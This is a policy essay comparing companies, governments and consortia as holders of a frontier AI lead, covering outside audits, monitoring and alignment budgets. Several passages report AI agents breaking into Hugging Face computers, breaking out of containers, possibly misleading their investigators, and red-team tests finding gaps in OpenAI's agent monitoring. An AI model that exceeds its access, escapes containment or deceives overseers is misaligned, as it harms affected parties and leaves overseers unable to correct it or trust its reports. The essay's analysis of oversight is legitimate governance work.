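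In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator, ASN, refused to let ITER weld the sectors. ASN had made this step a "hold point", which meant ITER needed its approval to proceed. ASN raised concerns about the edges, the radiation shielding and the weight on the building's foundations. Later that year ITER announced that it had found cracks in the cooling pipes of its thermal shields. It eventually lifted out a large section of the vessel that it had installed in May 2022.

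The hold point is a good example of a rule that stops work by default, but it came from the host country, whose nuclear safety laws ITER had agreed to follow. Slowness alone had not made ITER careful. In 2013, when the project was already years late, an outside management review recommended that it instil a nuclear safety culture.

ITER's slow pace has also given competitors plenty of time. Several private companies hope that, before ITER starts its research, they will get more energy out of a fusion reaction than they put in. China is still a member but is building its own smaller experimental reactor in Hefei. This competition is mostly good for fusion, but an AI consortium that moved as slowly would probably lose its lead long before it finished its safety work.

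### The F-35

The F-35 fighter programme was slow and expensive, but it was also rushed. Eight countries helped the United States pay for the aircraft's development, though American officials ran the programme. The Pentagon began buying the aircraft in 2007, long before it had finished testing the design, and then had to modify planes it had already bought. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of procurement, called this "acquisition malpractice".

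The estimated cost of developing and buying the American F-35 fleet rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $396 billion in 2012, while the planned number of aircraft fell from 2,866 to 2,457. The Pentagon didn't approve full-rate production until March 2024, after Lockheed Martin had delivered roughly 1,000 planes.

Having more partners did not make the aircraft programme more cautious. Each partner had old aircraft to replace, and many had factories making parts, so a halt would have hurt them too. An AI consortium could end up in the same position if it promised every member a data centre or early access to the model.

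The partners didn't always trust each other either. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system that might have collected information about the plane. Turkish firms made more than 900 of the plane's parts, and the programme went on buying some of them for years. An AI consortium might find new suppliers more easily, but an expelled member would still know how to build the model.

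### The AI coalitions that exist so far

Most international AI coalitions test models, secure supplies or discuss rules. The international network of AI safety institutes, formed in 2024, comes closest to being a joint safety body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) listed its members as Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. Kenya also took part in the network's first meeting that November.

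The institutes have run joint tests, some of which measured how models and agents behave in different languages. These tests help them compare methods, but the network can't stop a training run. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Belfield suggested building on the network to create an international inspectorate. He also proposed a separate American-led project with allies, which would start with a pilot and later absorb other frontier projects. He thought such institutions might take years or decades to build. Governments negotiated Intelsat in two years, which shows that they can move faster, but Intelsat didn't have to take over the work of several rich companies first.

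In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Two months earlier, 29 countries had signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China backs and says will promote international cooperation and governance. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that the signatories include Russia, Brazil, Cuba and ten African countries. Both initiatives are about governing AI, and neither would have the governments involved build a frontier model together.

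The United States has its own coalition, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Washington announced an expansion the following June (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). Its members include Japan, South Korea and Britain, which are all on MacAskill's list of founders. Working together on chips might make it easier for them to negotiate a joint project, but a supply agreement gives them no vote on what American companies train.

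The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the nearest thing to a multinational frontier project, is only days old. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes it as a non-profit research laboratory that will go beyond large language models and practise open science. The laboratory should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

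EFAI is small by frontier standards. It will start with a little over €1 billion, about what OpenAI spent every five days in the third quarter of 2026. That includes €800 million over five years from private partners such as the chip designer AMD. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of GPU time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 AI chips running constantly. These resources could support useful research, but they won't put EFAI in the lead unless its scientists find a much cheaper way to build powerful AI. If they do, their commitment to open science could help less careful developers catch up.

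The founders have a reason to hurry because they want to keep talented researchers in Europe and depend less on foreign technology. The day after the launch, President Macron said in Paris that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and could win the race, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. He was announcing a separate initiative by eight companies, but his government is also one of EFAI's founders. The Commission may push for stricter safeguards, since it had joined the call for mandatory testing ten weeks before it helped launch EFAI.

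EFAI will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that lets EU countries run a project together. Under EU law, the Commission has no vote in such a consortium's assembly, but it can veto decisions about work that certain EU programmes help fund. Whether this veto makes EFAI more cautious will depend on whether its statutes require a vote to continue work or a vote to pause it, because the Commission could block either.

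## Which lead-holder lets outsiders check its work?

The European Commission can use its veto over EFAI sensibly only if it knows what is happening in the laboratory. Any other outsider who might stop a dangerous project needs similar knowledge, and lead-holders differ in how much they would let outsiders see.

Good outside scrutiny requires four things. Examiners need access to the systems and to the staff who build them, enough independence that they won't lose a job or their next contract over a harsh finding, and freedom to publish. Somebody who reads their findings also needs the power to force a change. Few people have all four. An Anthropic engineer has excellent access but little independence, while a newspaper reporter is independent but can't inspect a training run. A judge can order a change but usually knows only the evidence the two sides present.

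Outside access will matter more as AI becomes more dangerous, because the lead-holder may never release its most dangerous model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models and would gain work from the deeper access it recommends, but it is right that a final test comes too late to catch that kind of accident.

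### Examiners inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research investigate its agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the researchers spent six days at OpenAI, four more than planned, because the company twice invited them back to see more data. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had encrypted and withdrawn from use, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves.

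The two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the agents, their instructions and the test they were taking. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what the agreement left out, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs would be good enough. An investigation with these limits can help explain an accident, but the public can't use it to judge how likely another one is.

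METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. METR also disclosed that it depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. Any investigator who needs an invitation will feel the same pressure. In METR's case, it affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions.

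OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. METR could at least tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation, and it reported that OpenAI had not.

One researcher from each nonprofit spent three weeks, overlapping with this investigation, testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and monitoring instructions, and interviews with about a dozen staff. The researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026).

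METR and Redwood found gaps and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they have not checked the repairs. OpenAI has also expanded the system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

The public learned less about OpenAI this time, even though outsiders saw more of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), METR had agreed to publish only a brief account in October. OpenAI could cut anything it considered sensitive "in its sole discretion", and METR had no right of its own to describe the cuts. Some secrecy was reasonable, because a detailed description of a flaw might help an agent exploit it. But the same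 rule would let a company hide a flaw that was merely embarrassing.

Anthropic has accepted a similar test. In March, a METR researcher with substantial access spent three weeks attacking some of the company's monitoring and security systems. METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had since patched, and concluded that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report.

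### The November pilot

In September, Altman followed Anthropic in promising outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot OpenAI announced two months later but argues that it doesn't keep this promise. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

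One pilot gives some outside examiners more time and better publication terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's two public reports, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

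Apollo's terms are stricter about what employees tell it. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. An engineer's private warning about a training run may therefore have little effect on the public report beyond a note that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

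Apollo has since said that OpenAI narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

The other assessors differ in their independence and in how much they can see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Transluce had earlier investigated OpenAI's agents uninvited, which showed that it will publish unwelcome findings. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

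None of these assessors can make OpenAI stop a training run. They have to persuade the company or embarrass it, or give a government a reason to act.

### What companies have promised and what the law requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each will also form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then.

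The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses its own deadlines faces no penalty under the accord (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The White House has considered making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. At the launch, however, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

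Each company will choose its own auditor, which weakens the auditor's independence. The Indian state of Gujarat once let factories hire the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment there, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. The six AI companies could pay into a similar fund, though there may be too few qualified auditors to assign them at random.

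California has had a binding disclosure law for frontier developers since January 2026. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI takes in every ten minutes, and the law doesn't require an outside audit.

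EU law gives officials more power to inspect models themselves. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to examine the model, including its source code. If the experts find a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it or to withdraw the model from the European market. Bot Mutiny notes that the Commission's AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The office must protect trade secrets, so the public may not see the answers.

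| Arrangement | Is it binding? | Cost to a company that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews and the November pilot | Only as private agreements | Bad publicity |
| White House accord | No | Bad publicity |
| California's disclosure law | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, or loss of the European market |

A voluntary promise can still create some legal risk. A company that advertised an audit and then skipped it might face a claim for misleading the public, like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

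### How governments escape examination

Neither law would reveal much about an American military project. A state can't regulate a federal agency without Congress's consent, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the Pentagon took over a frontier developer, the project could be exempt from the only binding disclosure rules in the table.

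Classification would restrict access further. Examiners would need security clearances, which the government grants and can withdraw, and they could go to prison for publishing what they found. Officials can also use secrecy to hide ordinary negligence. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, killing nine people. Three widows sued and asked for the accident report. The government said releasing it would endanger national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted that claim without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it revealed little about the equipment but showed that the Air Force had not installed heat shields that its own orders required.

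Governments also have legal immunities that companies lack. In 1984 a federal judge found that the Atomic Energy Commission had negligently failed to protect people living downwind of its bomb tests in Nevada, and awarded damages in ten cases. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 because Americans can't sue the federal government over its officials' policy choices, even careless ones.

The Atomic Energy Commission also had a conflict of interest as an examiner, because in 1954 Congress gave it the job of both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. Its safety staff had excellent access to reactors, but they worked for commissioners who wanted the industry to grow.

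In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published an estimate that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. A revision in the mid-1960s, which considered larger reactors, produced figures as high as 45,000. The commission did not release the revision until 1973, when critics threatened to sue. In public hearings that began in 1972, some of the government's own reactor scientists said they doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as well as the commission assumed. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave regulation and development to separate agencies.

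Congress had contributed to the problem through its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee had members with security clearances, a legal right to information and great influence over the commission, but it was also one of nuclear power's strongest supporters. An AI committee whose members had promised to beat China could have the same conflict of interest.

### Which checks work inside a secret programme?

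Legislators can examine a secret programme if the executive tells them about it. From 2009, staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed more than six million pages of records on the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The CIA improperly searched computers the staff were using. The committee approved a report of about 6,700 pages in 2012 but didn't publish even a summary until December 2014, after months of argument over redactions. The committee had enough access and independence to write a damning report, but the programme had ended before the public could read any of it.

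Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American agencies, can start sooner because they already work there. The CIA's inspector general criticised the interrogation programme in a secret 2004 report, while the programme was still running. But the secretary of defence can stop an inspector general's inquiry to protect national security, though he must tell Congress. Presidents can also remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, and a judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

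Courts and the press usually need a leak before they can check a secret government programme. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a secret surveillance programme because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government had monitored them. Four months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents about several programmes. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that one of them, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, was illegal, and Congress ended it that year. By then Snowden had spent two years in Russia, facing criminal charges at home. Few engineers on a secret AI project would take that risk, and if a catastrophe were close, a correction two years after a leak could come far too late.

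A better model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to examine the plants that make American nuclear weapons. Its experts have security clearances and can inspect the plants, but they don't work for the Energy Department, which owns the plants. They publish recommendations, and the energy secretary must accept or reject each one publicly. The board can't order a plant to close. In 2018 the department tried to restrict the board's access, and Congress acted the following year to protect that access.

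*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes an AI board with the power that the nuclear board lacks. Congress would authorise technical experts to approve or reject major decisions, especially the training of new models. Staff could also raise safety concerns through a representative who kept their names secret, and managers would have to resolve each complaint. The board would be valuable because public agencies tend to face weaker penalties than companies when they break safety rules. However, a president in a hurry would have a strong motive to oppose it, so Congress would probably have to create it when it first funded the project.

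### Inspection between members of a consortium

Governments in a consortium have good reason to inspect one another, because each could lose if a partner cheated. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Inspectors who answer to a rival government are unlikely to overlook a violation to please their hosts.

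These inspectors mainly check whether either country has diverted nuclear material, which they can weigh and count. Members of an AI consortium would find it harder to check whether a partner had copied a model or whether a training run was safe. They might also hide things from one another. In 2004 Brazil put panels around its new uranium centrifuges to hide the design from international inspectors. It eventually let the inspectors examine the surrounding pipes and valves.

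Rivalry makes consortium members watch for cheating more than for shared mistakes. If every member wants the model quickly, their inspectors might all fail to press hard on a worrying alignment test result. Outsiders would then have to step in, which a treaty can make very difficult.

United Nations peacekeepers almost certainly brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, but American courts dismissed the case because a 1946 treaty makes the UN immune from lawsuits. The UN apologised in 2016. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that other international bodies can generally be sued over their commercial activities, as foreign governments can, unless their founding agreements give them more immunity. The founders of an AI consortium could therefore choose how much immunity it would have from lawsuits in American courts.

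Even without immunity, a court may decide that it has no authority over a joint project. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to delay CERN's Large Hadron Collider until scientists had done more safety work. The judge ruled that she had no jurisdiction, because the United States had paid for only a small part of the collider and didn't control it. Their fears of a disaster were groundless, but she would have had to dismiss a case with much better evidence for the same reason.

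ITER's founders allowed more outside regulation, which is why the French regulator could halt its welding. An AI consortium could likewise accept the host country's inspectors, if the host had a capable AI regulator.

| | Private company | Single government | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weeks or months by invitation, though the EU can demand more (AI evidence) | Mostly officials with clearances (analogy) | Members' inspectors, and others only if the treaty allows it (analogy) |
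| Independence | Examiners often depend on the next invitation (AI evidence) | Weak inside the executive, stronger in Congress (analogy) | Strong between rivals, weaker when all want to hurry (analogy) |
| Freedom to publish | The company can cut secrets, and examiners can sometimes say so (AI evidence) | Little before declassification or a leak (analogy) | Depends on the treaty and the members' secrecy rules (analogy) |
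| Power to force a change | Governments can block a model's use (AI evidence) | The president, or Congress if it knows enough (analogy) | The members, and sometimes the host country (analogy) |

The AI evidence in the table comes mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have invited examiners in, so it is a weaker guide to companies that haven't. The European power to withdraw a model is untested, so the best evidence that a government can force a change is the American order against Anthropic in June. The British government's AI institute published an account of its own failed test, but it was examining a company's model and had no secret project to protect.

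Companies are probably more open to outsiders than a secret government project would be, but a change of control could quickly end that openness. If the US government took over OpenAI while Apollo's team was working there, the six evaluators would probably need security clearances to continue. Officials could then classify both of their reports.

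## Which lead-holder would invest most in alignment?

Outside examiners may discover that a model is misaligned, but somebody has to pay for the research needed to fix it. Good alignment research helps rival developers and protects people everywhere, so whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit.

### Who gains from the research

In economics, a public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its provider can't easily stop anyone from using. Markets tend to undersupply such goods. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this idea to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A company pays the full cost of its safety measures but can't capture all the benefits, and both companies and countries may wait for someone else to do the work.

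Alignment research is only partly a public good, because a developer can keep a method secret and gains customers if its own model becomes more reliable.

A simple calculation shows how much the division of benefits could matter. Suppose that spending x on alignment research brings the world a benefit of 20√x, so that each extra unit of spending achieves less than the one before. A decider that receives a share s of the benefit and pays the whole cost does best by maximising 20s√x − x, which gives

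x = 100s²

The best amount for the whole world is 100. A decider with half the benefit would spend only a quarter as much.

In the table, a company receives 1% of the public benefit. The United States receives 25% and the other eight founders of MacAskill's proposed consortium receive 18% between them, roughly their shares of the world economy. The second company also gains sales worth another 20%, a figure that is purely a guess.

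| Decider | Share of the benefit | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Company with no gain in sales | 1% | 0.01 |
| Company with better products | 21% | 4.4 |
| United States alone | 25% | 6.3 |
| Nine countries, each deciding for itself | 25% for the largest | 6.3, all of it American |
| Nine countries deciding together | 43% | 18.5 |

If the nine countries decide separately, the eight smaller ones pay nothing, because the United States has already bought more research than any of them would have paid for alone. A consortium can prevent this by fixing each member's contribution in advance, as CERN does based on national income. If the United States paid 52% of the budget, its stake in MacAskill's design, it would want a budget of about 23, and its partners, paying the rest, would want about 14. Even 14 is more than twice what the United States would spend by itself.

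These results depend on decision-makers believing the research is valuable. A chief executive who expects to die in a catastrophe might spend far more than the table suggests, while a defence secretary who thinks imperfect alignment is the smaller risk might spend far less. Blomquist and colleagues also point out that a great power may gain enough from safety to pay for it whatever others do, although acting alone could intensify the race.

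### Should a lead-holder share what it learns?

Giving alignment methods to a rival can make it safer for the lead-holder to wait. In the earlier worked example, a safer rival made the public-minded decider noticeably more patient and the company slightly more patient, but did not affect the fearful state. Such a state has little reason to share its methods, however good they are.

Sharing safety research may also help the rival develop AI faster. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to progress in AI as a whole. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers used it to make models better behaved, and it was also key to making them useful assistants. A government that wanted to publish safety research but keep its lead would have to decide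 whether the research would also help a rival build more capable AI.

### The part that customers will pay for

Pachocki divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment is whether a model tries to do the task it is given, and he calls research on it extremely relevant in practice. Value alignment is whether the model follows good principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. Customers notice failures of goal alignment every day but can rarely check value alignment, so sales are a poor guide to how much a company should spend on value alignment.

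Even so, Mowshowitz argues that the whole industry has invested so little in alignment that it now hurts profits, most visibly at OpenAI. He quotes the security researcher Joshua Saxe, who saw OpenAI's August pause as self-interested, since nobody wants to train models that keep breaking out of their containers. Mowshowitz agrees that the incentive is real but thinks OpenAI had long been less cautious than even its own interests required.

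A company has the strongest incentive to fix faults that disrupt training or embarrass it. Pachocki describes two main ways of training a model to behave well, and both can leave less obvious faults. Developers can reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, but this works best in situations similar to training. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but still broke into computers. Developers can also build on the examples of good conduct in a model's early training, but later training on very hard goals may teach it to bend its principles. A company could sell an excellent product without solving either problem.

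### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date over the following four years. The company disbanded the team less than a year later.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for more between reviews. One source said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

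Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised share of its computing power would have shrunk, because the promise covered only what the company had secured by mid-2023. OpenAI has said that its capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of its 2023 capacity is only about 2% of its 2025 capacity.

The team did publish research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other teams. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied that the company needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes, with more emphasis on testing the models it was building.

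Some of Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to get it computing power. He had lost that influence after voting to remove Altman in November 2023. Another source said the shortages started earlier. Either way, a few executives could take back a public promise without asking anyone outside the company. A legislature can also cut an alignment budget, but usually only by public vote.

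More researchers left that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned earlier, said in August 2024 that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 people to about 16. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

### What OpenAI moved in August 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and its new monitoring systems. It had also moved researchers, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company was putting more computing power into understanding how its models reason and act. None of these statements included an amount.

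The only figure OpenAI gave, that monitoring takes 20% extra compute, is easy to confuse with the old promise. The 20% applies only to the monitored work, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI didn't say what share of its total compute that work uses. If the monitored work used 30% of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would take another 6%. Monitoring also isn't alignment research, and Pachocki warns that one of the main methods, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable.

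The order in which OpenAI restarted work is a better sign of its priorities. When it had to move its research into more secure environments, it put safety and alignment projects first, while many other uses of Astra waited.

OpenAI was also merging safety and research under one vice president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A merger could bring alignment researchers closer to the people training the models, but it could also make it harder to tell how much of the combined budget goes to alignment.

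### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has plenty of money for alignment research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, held about $131 billion and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. If 1% of that computing power went to alignment research, it would be worth about $8 billion. But these figures show only what Anthropic could afford. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, which Anthropic tells investors it must achieve to keep up with rivals. That work needs many of the same researchers and chips as alignment research.

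Anthropic's ownership might help protect an alignment budget. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of its directors. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is really a safety body, and says the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Anthropic has also set safety goals with deadlines. By 1 January 2027, it wants an internal testing method that finds more weaknesses in its safeguards than the hundreds of people in its public reward scheme do. Those safeguards protect against misuse, so meeting the goal would be little evidence of progress on alignment.

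Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team said in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. These old growth rates don't give the team's share of the company's staff or computing power, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's promise or Anthropic's wealth.

### Public money

The Alignment Project is the closest existing thing to a consortium's alignment budget. The UK AI Security Institute created it to fund independent researchers worldwide, with money from governments, charities and companies. By early 2026 the fund had passed £27 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. OpenAI's grant of $7.5 million, then about £5.6 million, was roughly a fifth of that.

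The fund equals less than four hours of OpenAI's spending in the third quarter of 2026. EFAI, the new European consortium, will start with roughly 30 times as much money to build AI. Because the fund's research is a public good, most countries would benefit from it without paying for it.

The British institute's own budget was about £66 million a year in 2025, but this also covered tests for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. In the United States, Congress gave CAISI's predecessor $10 million in 2024. The National Science Foundation and the charity Open Philanthropy launched a $20 million programme on the safety of machine learning in 2023.

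| Funder | Money for safety | Money for building or using AI |
|---|---|---|
| British government | About £66 million a year for the AI Security Institute (2025) | Up to £500 million over several years to support British AI companies |
| American government | $10 million for CAISI's predecessor (2024) | $13.4 billion requested for autonomous military systems (2026 budget) |
| OpenAI | $7.5 million for the Alignment Project (2026), plus its own research | About $20.9 billion on everything in one quarter (2026) |

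None of these rows gives a true ratio of alignment to capability spending. Much of the Pentagon's request was for drones and other hardware, and OpenAI's internal alignment research probably costs far more than its grant. Still, the gap between the two American government figures is so wide that a more careful count would probably not close it. Other agencies fund some relevant work, but they would have to spend hundreds of times CAISI's early budget to approach the Pentagon's request.

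In theory, a consortium with fixed contributions should invest the most, followed by a government that counts the benefit to all its citizens. At present, companies probably do most of the alignment work, because they have the models, the chips and a commercial reason to fix at least some faults. A government that took over a frontier developer would inherit its researchers and computers but would still have to choose to use them for alignment.

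### Models, staff and the freedom to publish

OpenAI argues that frontier companies are uniquely placed to do research that needs the strongest models and a lot of computing power, but accepts that they have no such advantage in many other kinds of research, including theoretical work that might still matter if today's methods fail. The Alignment Project typically grants £50,000 to £1 million per project, which can pay for several mathematicians but not for a frontier training run.

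Governments also struggle to match companies' pay. The British institute has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, and most American civil servants can't earn much more than $200,000. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few leading AI researchers more than $100 million each. Some people will accept less for work they think is important, and the British institute has hired senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A consortium could set its own pay, as CERN does, though its members might object to paying staff more than their own ministers.

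Competition for staff also gives companies a reason to fund alignment properly. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, to lead similar research. A company that underfunds its alignment team can lose it to a rival, a risk that a single national project employing everyone in the field would not face. However, companies can direct computing power to whatever brings in users. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) quotes Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, who thinks the company's advantage now lies more in its hundreds of millions of users than in having the best model. If she is right, OpenAI can afford to spend more on long-term research but has less commercial need to.

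Alignment researchers have to be able to report that a method doesn't work, even if their company has based a product on it. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. An employee with much of her wealth in those shares would still have had good reason to keep quiet.

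Staff on a secret government project would have even more reason than company staff to withhold alignment results. A consortium might share its results among members first, which would at least let scientists from several countries check them. Publishing them more widely would be harder if a safety method also made models more capable, because any member that feared a rival would want to keep the method secret.

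## Which lead-holder do researchers expect to be safest near the brink?

Money for alignment research helps only if the lead-holder also waits for the results. Several researchers have asked which kind of lead-holder would have the time and the will to wait, and they disagree. They all rely on judgment and analogy because nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

### The case for a project with allies

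Belfield gives the most direct ranking. In 2024 he compared a private project, an American government project and a US-led project with allies on seven properties, four of which relate to caution. The best score is 1.

| | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

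Belfield calls a project safe if it doesn't deploy advanced AI until rigorous tests have shown it to be safe and aligned. He ranks companies last because competitors, shareholders and limited cash push them to deploy quickly, while other people bear much of the harm. A government would take more of that harm into account but would still want an advantage for its country. He ranks the allied project first, partly because several governments would discuss each decision and partly because he expects it to have a clear lead. The United States and its allies make nearly all of the most advanced chips, so a rival would struggle to keep up.

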